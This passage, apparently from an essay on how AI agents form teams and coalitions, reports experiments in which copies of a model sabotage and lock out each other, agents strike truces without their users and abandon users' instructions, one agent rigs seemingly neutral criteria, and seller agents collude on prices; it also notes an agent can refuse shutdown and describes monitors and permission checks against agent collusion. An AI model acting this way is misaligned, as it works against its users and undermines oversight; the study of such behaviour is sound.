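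Leaving a team also works differently in practice. An orchestrator's subagent has no other team to join. A Claude Code teammate has some power to stay, because it can refuse a request to shut down, but it cannot move to another user's team for better terms. A2A gives agents more freedom. A remote agent can reject a task, and a client can ask to cancel one, though the protocol does not guarantee that the cancellation will succeed.

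Finally, the theory assumes that a coalition will divide its earnings as agreed. A2A keeps a record of each task but sets no penalty for abandoning one. An agent can sign its card to prove that nobody has altered it, but Ghumare notes that the client must still decide whether to trust the organisation behind the signature. Companies would need ordinary contracts to cover an agent's withdrawal, and these would be hard to enforce because A2A lets an agent hide its tools, memory and plans from its clients.

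### What copying changes

Most of the theory starts with a fixed set of agents, but an orchestrator can create new ones at any time, including copies of existing ones.

In the example with two clients, the company could start a second copy of C. One copy would spend 30,000 tokens on client X's job, and the other would spend 10,000 on client Y's. The total would still be $16. In an overlapping coalition formation game, C's account, with its 40,000 tokens, would replace C as the agent that the two teams share.

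Teams of copies can share files, credentials and memory as well as a budget. OpenAI's subagents use the same files as the main agent and inherit its credentials for outside tools, so two groups of them can affect the same accounts even if they have no members in common. Qué!'s *Perplexity Teammates llega para plantar cara a OpenAI* (2026) describes a product from the search company Perplexity in which several agents divide the work and all carry over the user's memory.

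A persistent agent in two teams still differs from two copies if it has learned something that a new copy would have to learn. Anthropic reports that long-running teammates get better as they become familiar with their work. A new Claude Code teammate receives the project's general instructions and a prompt from the lead, but not the lead's earlier conversation. Suppose the second copy of C had to read 20,000 tokens of notes before it could start. The agents would have 160,000 tokens left, enough for two jobs from client Y but not for one from each client, so the total would fall from $16 to $12.

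Copies may also fail to tell each other what they have learned, judging by another experiment in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, and the facts favouring the better one were divided among them. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly, but groups running Mythos 5 did so about 85 per cent of the time, and groups running the other models only 17 to 36 per cent.

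A shared agent can also save work. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* gives the example of tracking a team's performance figures. A shared agent can track them once for everybody, while people with their own agents may repeat the work and end up without a common set of numbers.

Copies of an agent can each handle one project in a separate context window, but unless they communicate, they can promise the same tokens to different clients. A persistent agent that remembers both conversations can avoid this.

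Copies of the same model also tend to make the same choices. When 30 agents in an early version of Anthropic's game-building test started at once, 18 of them chose the same name for their version of the code. In a repeated game where agents could cooperate or betray each other, all the agents began betraying each other at the same time, which lowered their rewards. A model of coalition value should therefore not treat a second copy of an agent as an independent expert. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and run on different companies' models.

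### Conflicts, leaks and side agreements

An agent that works for two clients may receive conflicting instructions, like the assistant in Guo's thesis that interpreted financial rules for both a bank and its regulators. Giving each client a separate copy of the agent does not remove the conflict if the copies share something else.

Anthropic gave three copies of the same model access to one program on a shared server. Each had to rewrite the program in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. The agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. Anthropic ran 120 trials with each model, each lasting up to four hours. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of the trials ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most either ended with one agent locking the others out or did not end.

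If one persistent agent had received all three instructions, it could have seen that they were incompatible and asked which to follow, whereas the copies first had to work out why their changes kept disappearing.

In several trials, Mythos 5 agents reached a truce without their users' involvement, agreeing to hold a contest and keep whichever version of the program performed best. One agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour its own version. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions.

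Agents can make similar agreements about prices. In an Anthropic experiment, three to eight agents sold the same goods, each instructed to maximise its own profit. When they could talk privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched each other's prices by watching the public listings. To detect collusion, a monitor would therefore have to look at results, such as sellers' prices moving together, as well as agents' private messages. But similar prices are weak evidence of an agreement if the sellers use the same model, because copies may reach the same price independently.

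Information can leak between clients. In the two-client example, C sees material from both. Two copies of C would have separate context windows, but one client's material could still reach the other through shared files or memory. Under A2A, servers are supposed to keep clients' tasks apart, but the protocol does not define how to separate customers who use the same server, so each developer has to design that separation. Ghumare also warns that if agents pass a password along a chain of requests, every agent in the chain can read it. These warnings don't measure how often leaks occur.

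Claude Code has some protections against agents working together to get around the rules. If the user denies an agent permission for an action, the agent cannot get permission by passing the request to another agent. The software labels messages between agents so that the recipient does not mistake them for instructions from the user. In one mode, it also checks each message before delivering it. Anthropic can build in these checks because every message in a team passes through its software. When agents from different companies work together, each company controls only its own side.
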